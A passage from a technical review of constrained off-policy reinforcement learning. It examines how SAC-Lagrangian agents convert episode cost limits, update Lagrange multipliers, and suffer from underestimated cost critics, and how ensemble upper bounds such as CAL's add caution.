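| Evenly throughout | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| In the first 25 steps | 22.2 | 0.30 |
| In the last 25 steps | 0.001 | 2.50 |

The discounted cost measured from the first step is almost useless as an estimate of the episode cost. A policy that exactly meets the episode limit can appear to incur nine times that limit. Conversely, a robot could avoid hazards for 367 steps, spend the remaining 633 inside them and still appear to meet the limit.

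Averaging over every state the policy visits works much better. If the mix of states is stationary, meaning that it looks the same at every time step, the expected cost is the same number c̄ at each future step. The average of Q_c is then

c̄ + γ c̄ + γ² c̄ + … = c̄ / (1 − γ) = 0.025 / 0.01 = 2.5,

whatever the order of events. Episodes with a start and an end break this slightly. A cost at step 900 raises the value of hundreds of earlier states, but a cost at step 5 raises the value of only a handful. Costs bunched at the start therefore count for too little. With a threshold of 2.5, a robot could spend its first 79 steps in hazards and pass, and no other timing hides more. That is about three times the limit, which is bad, but far better than 633. On the navigation tasks, a new goal appears whenever the robot reaches the old one, so the even case is probably the closest.

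*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) avoids the conversion. Its costs are all 0 or 1, and the multiplier update compares the average raw cost per step with a permitted rate, which would be 0.025 for Car. The method still trains a discounted cost critic, but only the actor uses it.

### Whose states does the average cover?

The calculation above averages over the states that the current policy visits, but the loss for λ usually averages over the replay buffer, which also holds states that earlier policies visited.

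Papers often state one constraint and train on another. Wu and colleagues define theirs over the stationary states of the current policy, but their pseudocode updates λ on replay batches. As printed, it also takes the actions from the batch, though that may just be loose notation. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, state the constraint over initial states but average both the actor's loss and the multiplier's loss over the buffer. Based on the figures in the table, an initial-state constraint and a visited-state average can differ by a factor of more than 1,000 even when every estimate is exact.

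Old states in the replay buffer can make the batch mean of Q_c too high or too low. Suppose 30% of the buffer comes from an early phase in which the robot often entered hazards. The current policy has an average Q_c of 2.0 over its own states, which is within the limit, but 5.0 over the old ones, because many of them lie inside hazards and the robot would first have to drive out. The batch mean is 0.7 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 5.0 = 2.9, which is above the limit, so λ rises even though the current policy meets it. Now suppose the robot stayed far from hazards in the early phase, so that the average Q_c is 0.5 over the old states, while the current policy averages 3.0 over its own. The batch mean is 0.7 × 3.0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 2.25, so λ falls even though the current policy exceeds the limit.

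This mismatch affects the actor less than the multiplier. The actor learns which action is better in each state, and extra training on states it no longer visits does limited harm. The multiplier update reduces the whole batch to one number and compares it with a threshold, so the mix of states in the batch directly affects the result.

*SGPC* shows how easily the two averages get confused. Liu and colleagues estimate their critic's general offset as the batch mean of Q_c minus the measured discounted cost of recent episodes, and subtract it from the critic's estimates when they look for safer actions to guide the actor. They concede that the two terms involve different states and different remaining horizons, and call the correction a heuristic. For the policy whose costs all fall in the last 25 steps, a perfect critic would give a batch mean of 2.50, even if the buffer held only data from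 the current policy, while the measured discounted cost would be 0.001. The method would then subtract about 2.5 from estimates that were already correct.

### Critic estimates or measured costs

Both problems disappear if λ follows the measured cost of recent episodes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (mean episode cost − d)).

Here d is the plain episode limit. OmniSafe does this in both of its variants, after a warm-up period in which λ stays fixed. *RBGA* (2026), a method for dexterous robot manipulation, does the same, averaging over the episodes completed in the latest round of data collection. Other recent work still uses the critic. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on the control of buildings, updates λ from a cost critic's estimate. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a moving average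 of the batch estimates, which smooths out noise between batches but does not correct any consistent error.

Updating λ from measured costs can correct for a critic that is wrong by a constant factor. In the earlier two-policy example, a critic that underestimated cost by 20% led to a true cost of 31.25. If λ is updated from measured costs instead, it settles only when the true average cost is 25. The actor is still trained on cost estimates that are too low, but λ rises to 0.25, which cancels the error.

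If Q_c ranks actions in the wrong order, raising λ does not correct the error, because the actor relies on Q_c to reduce cost whatever source is used to update λ. If the critic assigns a lower cost to steering into a hazard than to avoiding it, the measured cost rises, λ rises with it, and the larger λ pushes the actor more strongly toward the hazard.

The clearest case for setting λ from measured costs comes from Safe SLAC, an agent that learns Safety Gym tasks from camera images. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) train a model that compresses the history of images into an estimate of the hidden state, which the actor and critics take as input. They found that bias in the cost critic was enough to prevent the agent from learning safe policies when they also used the critic to set λ. The TD3 paper's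 remedies for biased critics did not help. Hogewind and colleagues attribute the bias to the camera's limited view, the off-policy data and the one-step targets.

With λ tied to the real undiscounted cost of each training episode, Safe SLAC reached safe policies on nearly all of six tasks, with three runs per task and a limit of 25. Hogewind and colleagues give no figures for the version with the critic-driven multiplier, and learning from images is harder than learning from lidar, so their result does not settle the question for ordinary sensors. (Anyone reimplementing the method should also know that the printed loss for λ has a faulty sign and bracket, and would only ever lower the multiplier. The text describes the update correctly.)

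Measured costs arrive only when an episode ends, so a run of a million steps with full-length episodes yields about 1,000 measurements, whereas the critic gives a new estimate at every gradient step. Simsir and colleagues had the problem of too few measurements with their method, which adjusts a multiplier in the same way but applies it to a learned prediction of when the next cost will occur. On the simulated swimmer, whose episodes never end early, the multiplier adapted too slowly for the length of the run when the step size was small.

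The measurements also come from the policy in training, which includes exploration noise. Simsir and colleagues report that cost in noise-free evaluation can differ appreciably from cost in training, so a multiplier that holds training cost at 25 does not guarantee the same test cost.

In return, measured costs allow a guarantee that doesn't depend on any network being accurate. Every unit of excess cost pushes λ up, and λ can't pass its ceiling λ_max, so the excess can't go on accumulating. Simsir and colleagues divide the excess by d in their update and prove that, after N updates, the average of the measured costs is at most

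d + d (λ_max − λ₀) / (η N),

provided that λ never hits the ceiling. They use d = 25, a ceiling of 10 and a starting value of 0. Their navigation runs last 3 million steps, which allows at most 3,000 updates. With η = 0.055, their setting for CarGoal1, the bound is 26.5. With η = 0.005, their setting for PointGoal1, it is 41.7. The bound covers the average over the whole run and leaves any single policy, including the final one, free to exceed the limit.

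### Settings that decide whether training works

The losses leave many choices open, and published versions of SAC-Lagrangian differ widely. The table lists four that use measured costs.

| Version | Learning rate of λ | Ceiling on λ | Learning rate of the actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RBGA* | 10⁻³ | 5 | 10⁻³ |
| Simsir and colleagues, velocity and Circle tasks | 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Simsir and colleagues, Goal tasks | 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
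| Hogewind and colleagues | 2 × 10⁻⁶ (text) or 2 × 10⁻⁴ (table) | none given | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

**The learning rate of λ.** Safe SLAC clearly failed only on DoggoGoal1, where cost ended slightly above the limit. Raising the rate from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁶ made the agent markedly safer but reduced its return. Hogewind and colleagues conclude that their procedure is sensitive to this setting, so the hundredfold discrepancy between the rates in their text and their table matters. When the episode cost is 50 above the limit, the rate in the text adds 0.0001 to λ per update, and the rate in the table adds 0.01. Simsir and colleagues found the step size the least transferable of the settings they tuned for their own method. They used values from 0.002 for the hopper to 0.12 for the humanoid.

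The effect of λ's learning rate also depends on the units of the cost. An episode cost of 31 exceeds the limit of 25 by 6, but the matching critic estimate of 3.1 exceeds the equivalent limit of 2.5 by only 0.6. At the same learning rate, λ therefore changes ten times faster when the update uses episode costs than when it uses critic estimates.

**Learning λ through its logarithm.** Some implementations update log λ instead of λ. The multiplier then stays positive without clipping and changes by a percentage at each step, which helps when its right order of magnitude is unknown. But it can be very slow to leave a small starting value. The baseline of Simsir and colleagues updates log λ with Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales gradients by their recent size, so each update moves log λ by roughly one learning rate, whether the agent is over the limit by 1 or by 100.

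On the velocity tasks, the SAC-Lagrangian baseline starts λ at 0.001 and updates it once per completed episode at a rate of 10⁻⁴. The swimmer completes about 1,000 episodes in its run, so log λ can move by about 0.1 and λ can reach about 0.0011. If the listed settings are complete, the baseline hardly enforces the limit on that task. On the Goal tasks, it updates λ at every gradient step after the first 100,000 environment steps, for about 725,000 updates in all. Even at a rate of 10⁻⁵, that is enough to change λ by a factor of more than 1,000. A poor score for SAC-Lagrangian in a comparison may therefore reflect a multiplier that had too few updates to change much.

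If the agent takes a long time to satisfy a constraint, the multiplier λ can grow very large. Roy and colleagues warn that the actor's updates then become very large too and destabilise learning. Capping λ prevents this, but if meeting the limit requires a larger λ than the cap allows, λ stays at the cap and cost stays above the limit.

OmniSafe instead divides the whole actor loss by 1 + λ, so the reward term has weight 1/(1 + λ) and the cost term λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 9, these weights are 0.1 and 0.9. The division preserves the trade-off between reward and cost but keeps the size of the update bounded. FSRL, another open-source library, also offers a rescaling option. Roy and colleagues get a similar effect with a softmax, which makes the weights on the reward and all the constraints positive and sum to 1.

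In October 2026, Simsir and colleagues reported that their SAC-Lagrangian baseline needed an unusually slow actor on the Goal tasks. When they raised the actor's learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is still below FSRL's default of 5 × 10⁻⁴, the return on PointGoal1 fell to about zero. A slow actor may help because the critics have to track a policy that keeps changing. In the working configuration, the critics' learning rate is 200 times the actor's, and the actor updates once for every two critic updates.

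The observation concerns a single task, and Simsir and colleagues do not isolate the cause. A low learning rate is also not always right. For the Circle tasks, they raised the actor's learning rate in a competing method from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ and made several other changes. Wu and colleagues, who devised that method, list 3 × 10⁻⁴ in their paper.

More training on the same data does not make up for poor settings. Wu and colleagues tested competing off-policy methods with 1, 10 and 20 updates per environment step on the velocity-limited hopper and a Point Button task. The extra updates improved returns but did not bring the methods any closer to satisfying the cost limit.

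Costs are never negative, so with a cost of at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the true Q_c lies between 0 and 100. An ordinary cost critic network can output values outside this range, and training pushes the actor toward actions with low estimated Q_c. In one run without a lower bound on the critic's output, Simsir and colleagues saw the cost estimate fall to about −800 while the return collapsed. They now keep the critic's output at or above zero. This bound rules out impossible negative values but doesn't correct other underestimates, such as an estimate of 1 when the true cost is 4.

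## Why does the learned cost estimate come out too low?

A cost critic overestimates the cost of some actions and underestimates the cost of others. Even if these errors average zero over all actions, the critic will tend to underestimate the cost of the agent's policy. This is because training shifts the actor toward actions with low cost estimates, and an estimate can be low because the action is safe or because the critic is wrong about it.

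### Picking the lowest of several noisy estimates

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, described the effect for reward. They studied Q-learning, in which the agent has a fixed list of actions and each training target uses the highest estimate on the list. The highest of several noisy estimates is on average above the highest true value, even if each estimate is right on average. With cost, the agent looks for the lowest value instead, and the same argument gives

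E[min Q̂_c(s, a)] ≤ min Q_c(s, a),

where Q̂_c is the critic's estimate, Q_c is the true discounted cost and the minimum runs over the actions. Wu and colleagues use this inequality to explain why SAC-Lagrangian underestimates cost.

Suppose Car can choose among ten actions, each with a true discounted cost of 2.5, which matches an episode limit of 25. The critic's errors are independent across actions and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The lowest of the ten estimates is then 1.73 on average, which is 0.77 below the true cost, even though the critic is unbiased for each action. The average lowest estimate is 2.22 with two actions and 1.25 with a hundred.

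The bias is largest when the actions are equally good. If one action costs 2.5 and the other nine cost 5, the action with the lowest true cost almost always has the lowest estimate, and the bias is below 0.001. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that for n equally good actions with errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the average bias is ε(n − 1)/(n + 1). The discount factor multiplies this bias when the estimate enters a training target. They expected navigation with fine-grained movements to come close to this maximum, because many small movements lead to places of about equal value. In continuous control, every action has infinitely many neighbours with nearly the same cost. But a network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so the errors for neighbouring actions are not independent, and the infinite set behaves more like a limited number of separate estimates.

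The actor in SAC-Lagrangian doesn't minimise cost alone. It looks for a high value of Q_r − λQ_c, so the strength of the effect depends on λ. Suppose the ten actions also have equal true rewards, and the reward estimates have independent errors with standard deviation σ_r. If the actor picks the action with the best combined score, the critic underestimates the cost of that action on average by

1.54 × λσ_c² / √(σ_r² + λ²σ_c²),

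where σ_c is the standard deviation of the cost errors and 1.54 is the constant for ten actions. With both standard deviations at 0.5, the shortfall is 0 at λ = 0, 0.34 at λ = 0.5, 0.54 at λ = 1 and 0.69 at λ = 2. A larger multiplier pushes the actor towards actions that are safe, and also towards actions that only look safe. The cost estimates are therefore least trustworthy when the agent has been over the limit for some time and λ has grown.

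### Gradient steps instead of a minimum

The target for SAC-Lagrangian's cost critic uses a next action from the current actor and takes no minimum, so it is less obvious whether the bias carries over to such methods. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), which introduced TD3, proves that it does for reward, under some basic assumptions, when a deterministic actor follows the critic's gradient. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to cost when the agent is over the limit and the update is meant to reduce cost.

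The argument compares two small steps of equal length from the same actor. One step follows the gradient of the estimated cost and leads to policy A. The other follows the gradient of the true cost, which no real agent knows, and leads to policy B. Three comparisons then hold on average:

- The estimated cost of A is at most the estimated cost of B, because A took the steepest way down on the estimate.
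- The estimated cost of B is at most the true cost of B, provided that the critic does not overestimate there.
- The true cost of B is at most the true cost of A, because B took the steepest way down on the true cost.

Together, the comparisons imply that the estimated cost of A is at most its true cost. The second comparison is an assumption, which holds with equality if the errors average zero at B but can fail if the critic generally overestimates. The proof therefore shows that there is downward pressure on the updated policy's estimated cost, but it doesn't settle whether the estimate ends up too low. An actor that samples its actions from a bell curve, as in SAC, averages over some of the critic's errors, which should weaken this pressure.

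Some methods do put the minimum in the target. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) defines the safety critic for its version of Lagrangian SAC with a minimum over all possible next actions, so the 1993 inequality applies directly. Such a target would be too low even with a perfect critic, because it is based on the cost of always taking the safest available action from the next step on. If the current actor would choose an action with a cost of 4 in the next state, but the safest action there has a cost of 1.5, the target uses 1.5.

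### How small errors add up

Temporal-difference learning turns a small bias into a large one because each estimate serves as a target for the estimates before it. Suppose the selection of actions makes every next-state estimate too low by 0.01. The first update passes on a bias of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. In the following round, the next-state estimate already contains this bias and loses another 0.01 through selection. If B is the accumulated bias, each round replaces it with

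0.99 × (B + 0.01),

which settles at B = 0.99, or 99 times the original error. It is halfway there after about 70 rounds.

The critic's estimate is the same as if it had learned perfectly from a cost signal that was 0.0099 too low at each step. A policy with a true cost of 0.0349 per step appears to have a cost of 0.025, and its discounted cost of 3.49 appears as 2.5. The agent therefore accepts this policy as exactly at the limit, although its cost over a 1,000-step episode is about 35 instead of the permitted 25.

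Lowering the discount factor reduces the accumulated bias, but it also reduces the threshold by about the same proportion. Li and colleagues use γ = 0.975 for navigation, where an error of 0.01 per round accumulates to 0.39. The limit of 10 per 400 steps converts to a discounted limit of 1.0, so the bias is 39% of the threshold, almost the same share as before. A lower discount factor therefore helps only if it also makes the individual errors smaller, which it may do because the critic then has to predict smaller numbers.

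By these figures, the critic would have to be extremely accurate. To keep the accumulated bias below 0.25, a tenth of the threshold at γ = 0.99, the bias per round must stay below about 0.0025. If the minimum is taken over ten equally good actions, the standard deviation of the errors could be no more than 0.0016. Thrun and Schwartz derived similarly strict requirements for reward. In a task with five actions, a path of 60 steps and a reward of 1 at the goal, they expected Q-learning to fail unless the errors stayed below 0.00943. In their experiments with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal and avoid an obstacle, the best of their function approximators failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98.

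Such worst-case calculations are too pessimistic for modern agents, which learn with a discount factor of 0.99. The calculations assume that selection adds the full bias in every round and that nothing corrects it. In practice, the actor changes slowly, and new experience corrects some of the errors. *C-MCTS* (2023) describes this correction for an agent that plans by tree search with a learned safety critic. If the critic underestimates the cost, the agent can carry out an unsafe run in a detailed simulator, and the data from that run raise the estimate. If the critic overestimates the cost, the search discards the option, which makes the agent safe but possibly too cautious.

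Low cost estimates are therefore easier to correct than high ones, but the agent has to incur the actual cost first. Until then, underestimates also spread further into the estimates for earlier states, because the policy seeks out actions with low estimates. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy tends to avoid actions with high cost estimates, so overestimates seldom enter the targets for earlier states.

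The correction can also be slow when the buffer is large. If the robot drives through a hazard for 60 steps and the buffer holds a million transitions, a random batch of 256 will include one of those 60 only about once in 65 updates. The other updates affect the critic's cost estimate for the hazard only indirectly.

### Why the level of a cost estimate matters

Reward critics are biased too, but the actor's update depends only on whether they rank actions correctly, while the multiplier's update depends on the level of the cost estimate. Suppose the policy has a true discounted cost of 3.0, the critic estimates 2.0 and the limit is 2.5. With a learning rate of 0.001, the update lowers the multiplier λ by 0.0005 when it should raise it by the same amount. Each such update weakens the penalty on cost even though the policy is over the limit.

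In the earlier example of Car heading for a hazard, driving straight on and steering round it tie at λ = 0.4. If the critic underestimates both costs by 1, they still tie at 0.4, so the actor would still choose correctly for any given λ. But if λ starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.0005 per update, it reaches 0.4 after 200 updates, and below that the actor prefers to drive through the hazard.

λ stops falling once the policy has become unsafe enough to raise the estimated cost to the limit of 2.5. The true cost is then 3.5, equivalent to an episode cost of 35. Training appears to have converged because the estimate matches the limit and λ is steady, and only measuring the cost of real episodes would show the violation.

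An error in the cost estimate reverses the direction of the update only if the limit lies between the estimate and the true cost. If the true cost were 6 and the estimate 5, with a limit below both, λ would still rise, but more slowly. However, the best policy usually has a cost exactly at the limit d, so a successful agent spends much of its training close to d, where even a small error can reverse the update. An overestimate can also reverse it. If the true cost is 2.0 and the estimate is 3.0, with the limit between them, λ rises even though the policy meets the limit, and the agent gives up reward unnecessarily.

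Some agents update λ from measured costs, which avoids this bias but adds noise. Roy and colleagues, who measure cost with fresh data from the current policy, explain that SAC is usually updated after every environment step, which would leave only one sample for each multiplier update. Collecting a larger sample while the policy stays fixed makes learning much less efficient. For a policy that spends 2.5% of its steps in hazards, a single step gives a cost of either 0 or 1, while 1,000 independent steps would give a total cost of 25, plus or minus about 5. Real steps are less informative than independent ones because each hazard visit lasts for many steps.

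### The lower of two critics

*Error Controlled Actor-Critic* (2021) notes that taking the lower of two estimates, as SAC and TD3 do for reward, makes overestimation less likely but underestimation more likely. This is a reasonable tradeoff for reward, because an agent that avoids an action with an underestimated reward loses some return.

For cost, the same rule of taking the lower of two critics' estimates adds to an existing bias toward underestimation, which is the dangerous direction. With a true cost of 2.5 and two independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the lower estimate averages 2.22, before the actor has selected anything. In practice, the two critics' errors are strongly correlated because both train on the same data and targets. Even with a correlation of 0.99, however, the lower estimate is on average about 0.028 below the true cost. If this happened in every round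 at γ = 0.99, the error would accumulate to 2.8, more than the threshold of 2.5.

*Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (Saglam, Duran and colleagues, 2021) found that methods designed to prevent overestimation underestimate significantly when the reward signal has a high variance. The paper studied ordinary reward on continuous control tasks, but a sparse cost has a high variance relative to its mean. For example, a cost of 1 in 2.5% of steps and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of 0.156, about six times its mean. A cost critic that copied the reward critics' design would therefore be at particular risk of underestimation.

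A developer who reuses the reward critics' code for cost critics can easily make the mistake of taking the lower of two cost estimates. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) trains two critics to predict future cost and builds their targets from the lower estimate, explicitly to prevent overestimation. The effect may be limited, because the agent also simulates several steps ahead with a learned model and uses the critics to estimate cost beyond that horizon. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the highest of its cost critics' estimates, so that a single underestimate cannot make an action look safe.

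### Sparse costs, old data and untried actions

The selection effect depends on errors in the cost estimate, and several features of off-policy training make these errors larger. Some of these features also lower the estimate directly.

**Sparse costs.** A new network usually outputs values near zero, and costs are never negative, so a cost critic typically starts out too low and rises slowly. Suppose its estimates are too low by the same amount everywhere and it fits each new target perfectly. With γ = 0.99, a target computed from a slow-moving copy of the critic closes only 1% of the remaining gap, and the copy moves only 0.5% of the way towards the critic at each update. The gap therefore shrinks by 0.005% per update and takes about 14,000 updates to halve. With one update per environment step, that is 14 episodes of 1,000 steps in which the agent acts on estimates that are much too low.

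Rare costs slow the process further because few transitions carry information about danger. If 2.5% of the steps in the buffer have a cost, a batch of 256 contains about six of them. In the traffic task of Li and colleagues, the limit allows one collision per thousand episodes, and an episode lasts at most 240 steps. A buffer of 512,000 transitions filled by a policy exactly at that limit would contain about two collisions, which is too few for any critic to distinguish a true rate of one per thousand episodes from two per thousand.

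*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) treats sparse costs as an estimation problem, separate from the constrained problem itself. The method learns from a fixed dataset in which the cost appears only at the moment of failure, and spreads that cost over the earlier steps that made the failure more likely. The total cost of each trajectory stays the same on average, so the Lagrangian and the best policy do not change. Because the critic now gets a signal throughout the trajectory, it can estimate the cost of early states more accurately from the same amount of data.

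Wu and colleagues saw the effect of sparse costs even in their method, which is designed to overestimate cost. Its estimate was above the true cost from the start on the velocity-limited hopper, but not early in training on PointButton2, where costs are rare.

The replay buffer holds data from earlier policies, and the critic is most accurate where that data is most plentiful. As the policy changes, it reaches situations that are rarer in the buffer, where the critic's errors are larger. Wu and colleagues argue that this is why the selection bias is worse off-policy. Old data doesn't consistently push the estimate up or down, but it makes the errors larger, so when the actor selects actions for their low estimated cost, the estimates can be further below the true cost.

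The critic's design can also make the estimate too low. Simsir and colleagues train a safety critic that receives only the state and learns the risk of incurring a cost soon. They acknowledge that when such a critic is trained on replayed data, it learns the risk under the mixture of policies in the buffer instead of under the current policy. If the older policies were safer than the current one, the estimate is too low. Q_c largely avoids this error because it takes the action as an input and its targets use a new action from the current actor.

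The learned cost estimate can be too low for actions that are missing from the replay buffer, because the network has to extrapolate to them. Suppose the buffer contains left-wheel forces between 0 and 0.5 near a hazard, and the estimated cost falls from 4 to 2 over this range because more force turns the robot further away. If the network continues the trend, it will predict a cost of 0 at full force, but full force might swing the robot into a second hazard at a cost of 5. The actor follows the slope towards full force, and the buffer has no data there to correct the estimate.

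An agent that still gathers data will eventually try an action whose cost it underestimates and learn the true cost. An agent that trains only on a fixed dataset cannot, so research on that setting shows the problem most clearly. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) warns that data gathered by other policies can lead to underestimated costs and unsafe policies. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) trains its cost critic to assign at least a minimum cost to unsafe actions and to actions outside the dataset. An off-policy agent that updates many times between environment steps falls between these settings, because its actor can follow an incorrect cost gradient a long way before any new data arrive.

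### Measurements of the bias

Researchers measure the bias by running the current policy in the simulator, adding up the discounted costs and comparing the total with the critic's estimate. Wu and colleagues did this for SAC-Lagrangian on two example tasks in 2024, using 100 test episodes per measurement. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the agent exceeded the limit.

Wu and colleagues compare the critic's estimates with the average discounted cost of whole episodes, measured from the start, but do not specify over which states they average the estimates. This weakens the comparison, because the two averages can differ widely even for a perfect critic, as the previous section showed. A separate test gives better evidence that the bias matters. When Wu and colleagues removed only the upward correction of the cost estimate from their full method, violations rose significantly,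 and on PointButton2 and CarButton1 the agent never settled within the limit.

Off-policy data are only one cause of the underestimate. Gao and colleagues measured the bias in two methods that learn from fresh data. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) limits how far each update may move the policy, and PID Lagrangian uses a multiplier that also reacts to how quickly the cost is changing. They computed the true values from 1,000 episodes of the current policy. Both methods consistently and significantly underestimated cost across several environments, so the selection effect and the accumulation through targets appear even without a replay buffer.

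The most detailed recent measurements of off-policy agents come from Li and colleagues (2026). They tracked the bias in the cost critics' estimates throughout training by comparing them with the trajectories recorded during evaluation, using five navigation tasks and ten runs per method. Early in training, the estimates were too low and the agents exceeded the cost limit both while gathering data and in tests. The bias then converged to zero in their proposed method. The other off-policy methods, all of which already included some form of cautious cost estimation, became too conservative or remained unstable.

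Li and colleagues conclude that underestimation is "the major bottleneck" when costs are sparse, and that the exploration strategy matters less. They infer this partly from when the violations occur and partly because changing the exploration strategy made little difference on these tasks. The timing alone is weak evidence, because a new agent's policy is also untrained and would break the limit at first even with perfect cost estimates. A direct test would be to give the agent accurate estimates from the start and count the violations that remain.

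### A cost estimate of −800

In the most extreme case, Simsir and colleagues saw the cost estimate in their SAC-Lagrangian baseline fall to about −800, although the possible range was 0 to 100. The critic's output had no lower bound, and they attribute the divergence to the actor, which keeps minimising λQ_c even below zero. The multiplier in this baseline depended on the measured cost of real episodes, so the false estimate could not affect it directly.

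A simple calculation shows how such a loop can make the estimate diverge. Suppose the average estimate has fallen slightly below zero, and the actor always selects a next action whose estimate is 2% more negative than the average. Each round of targets then multiplies the estimate by 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098. If we ignore the observed costs, which are too small to matter once the estimate is large, the estimate would go from −1 to −800 in about 690 rounds. It grows in magnitude whenever the gap between the selected action and the average exceeds about 1%, because discounting removes only 1% per round. The bias levelled off at 0.99 in the earlier example, where the error was fixed at 0.01, but it has no such ceiling if the errors grow in proportion to the estimate.

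The false costs also outweigh the reward. When the cost estimate is −800, a 1% difference between two actions is 8 units, which counts for 4 in the actor's objective at λ = 0.5. In the hazard example, the reward estimates of the two actions differed by only 1. The actor then responds almost entirely to errors in the cost critic, which fits the collapse in return that Simsir and colleagues observed. Their case shows that the loop can happen, but they mention it only briefly to justify a setting and do not report how often it occurred.

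In 1993, Thrun and Schwartz observed the opposite error for rewards. With one of their network types, the learned values often exceeded the correct ones by 10 or more, in a task where the largest possible value was 1.

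## How can the cost estimate be made cautious without stopping the agent from learning?

A cautious agent uses a cost estimate that is deliberately too high or a limit that is deliberately too low. If the estimate is never below the true cost, every policy that appears to meet the limit does meet it. But either form of caution also rules out some policies that would have met the real limit. Wu and colleagues point out that this shrinks the space in which the agent can search for reward.

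Overestimating cost lowers the agent's return, as the earlier two-policy example shows. The safe policy has a return of 0 and a cost of 0, the fast one has a return of 10 and a cost of 50, and the limit is 25. If the critic overestimates cost by 10%, the fast policy appears to cost 55, and the agent drives fast with probability 25/55. Its true cost is then 22.7 and its return is 4.55, instead of the 5 it could get with an accurate estimate. A uniform error of this size does modest harm, but the harm is greater if the overestimate is largest where the agent has little data, because the agent then avoids those actions and never corrects the estimate.

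### A floor at zero and a second critic

Costs are never negative, so the simplest correction is to stop the estimate from falling below zero:

y = c + γ max(0, Q_c(s′, a′)).

Flooring the cost estimate at zero takes almost no computation, and it prevents the kind of divergence Simsir and colleagues saw, with an estimate of about −800. But it adds hardly any caution where the agent needs it. With a true cost of 2.5 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate practically never reaches zero, so the floor has almost no effect. In a state with a true cost of 0, the floor cuts off the negative errors and raises the average estimate to 0.2, so it mostly makes safe states look slightly dangerous. Clipping the network's own output can also stall training, because the gradient is zero below the floor and a critic that has sunk too low gets no signal to raise its estimate. A smooth function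 that is always positive avoids this.

A stronger correction is to train two cost critics and use the larger estimate in the target, which mirrors what SAC and TD3 do for reward:

y = c + γ max(Q_c1, Q_c2)(s′, a′).

In the earlier example, ten actions each had a true cost of 2.5, and the lowest of their ten estimates averaged 1.73. Using the larger of two independent estimates for each action raises that average to 2.16, so the second critic removes a little over half of the underestimate.

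Gao and colleagues tried this with the PID Lagrangian method on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. It reduced but did not eliminate the underestimation. They attribute the remaining underestimation to correlation between the two networks, which stay similar because they change slowly.

The same rule can also overestimate the cost. For any single action, the larger of two estimates is too high on average, and that error carries over from one target to the next, as an underestimate does. The net error depends on whether the actor's choice of actions lowers the estimate more than taking the maximum raises it, and the method has no setting to adjust the balance.

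### The ensemble upper bound

Wu and colleagues' method, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), does have such a setting. It trains E cost critics with the same architecture on the same data, and they differ only in their initial weights. For each state and action, the agent uses

Q_UCB = m + k·s,

where m is the mean of the E estimates, s is their standard deviation (with E in the denominator) and k sets the degree of caution. UCB stands for upper confidence bound. The idea is that critics disagree where they have seen too little data.

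Suppose four critics estimate the cost of an action at 1.8, 2.0, 2.4 and 3.0. The mean is 2.3 and the squared deviations average 0.21, so s is 0.46. The bound is 2.53 for k = 0.5 and 3.22 for k = 2. If every action in the batch had these estimates and the discounted limit were 2.5, λ would fall at k = 0 and rise at k = 0.5.

The margin also changes which actions the actor chooses. Suppose the critics estimate the cost of a second action at 2.3, 2.4, 2.4 and 2.5. Its mean of 2.4 is higher than the first action's, but its bound for k = 0.5 is only 2.44. With equal rewards, the actor now chooses the second action because the critics' estimates for it are closer together.

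In CAL, each critic trains on its own target copy, without the margin. Only the actor and the multiplier use Q_UCB. The added caution therefore doesn't accumulate through the targets, whereas it can when the target uses the larger of two estimates.

The next table extends the ten-action example and gives the average of the lowest estimate when every action truly costs 2.5. The critics' errors for an action are independent in the middle column and have a correlation of 0.9 in the right-hand column.

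| Estimate for each action | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Larger of two critics | 2.16 | 1.83 |
| Mean of four critics (k = 0) | 2.12 | 1.76 |
| Mean of four critics, k = 0.5 | 2.29 | 1.82 |
| Mean of four critics, k = 2 | 2.69 | 1.99 |

Even with independent errors, k = 0.5 leaves the estimate too low in this example. Wu and colleagues still use 0.5 on every task except PointPush1, where they use 0.8. A real actor is also trained to increase reward, so it exploits errors in the cost estimate less than this calculation assumes.

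In CAL's ablation, a larger k generally lowered cost in both training and testing, but too large a value limited the return. With k = 0, which is the version described earlier, the agent's cost never settled within the limit on PointButton2 and CarButton1. All of the agents kept CAL's other component, a quadratic penalty on exceeding the limit, so without the margin, the penalty was not enough on those two tasks.

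No formula gives k in advance. Wu and colleagues concede that k alone cannot precisely control the size of the margin, because the margin also depends on how much the critics disagree, which is unstable. They also tried measuring uncertainty with a variance that a network learns by temporal differences, as in *WCSAC*, but found it less stable than the spread of an ensemble.

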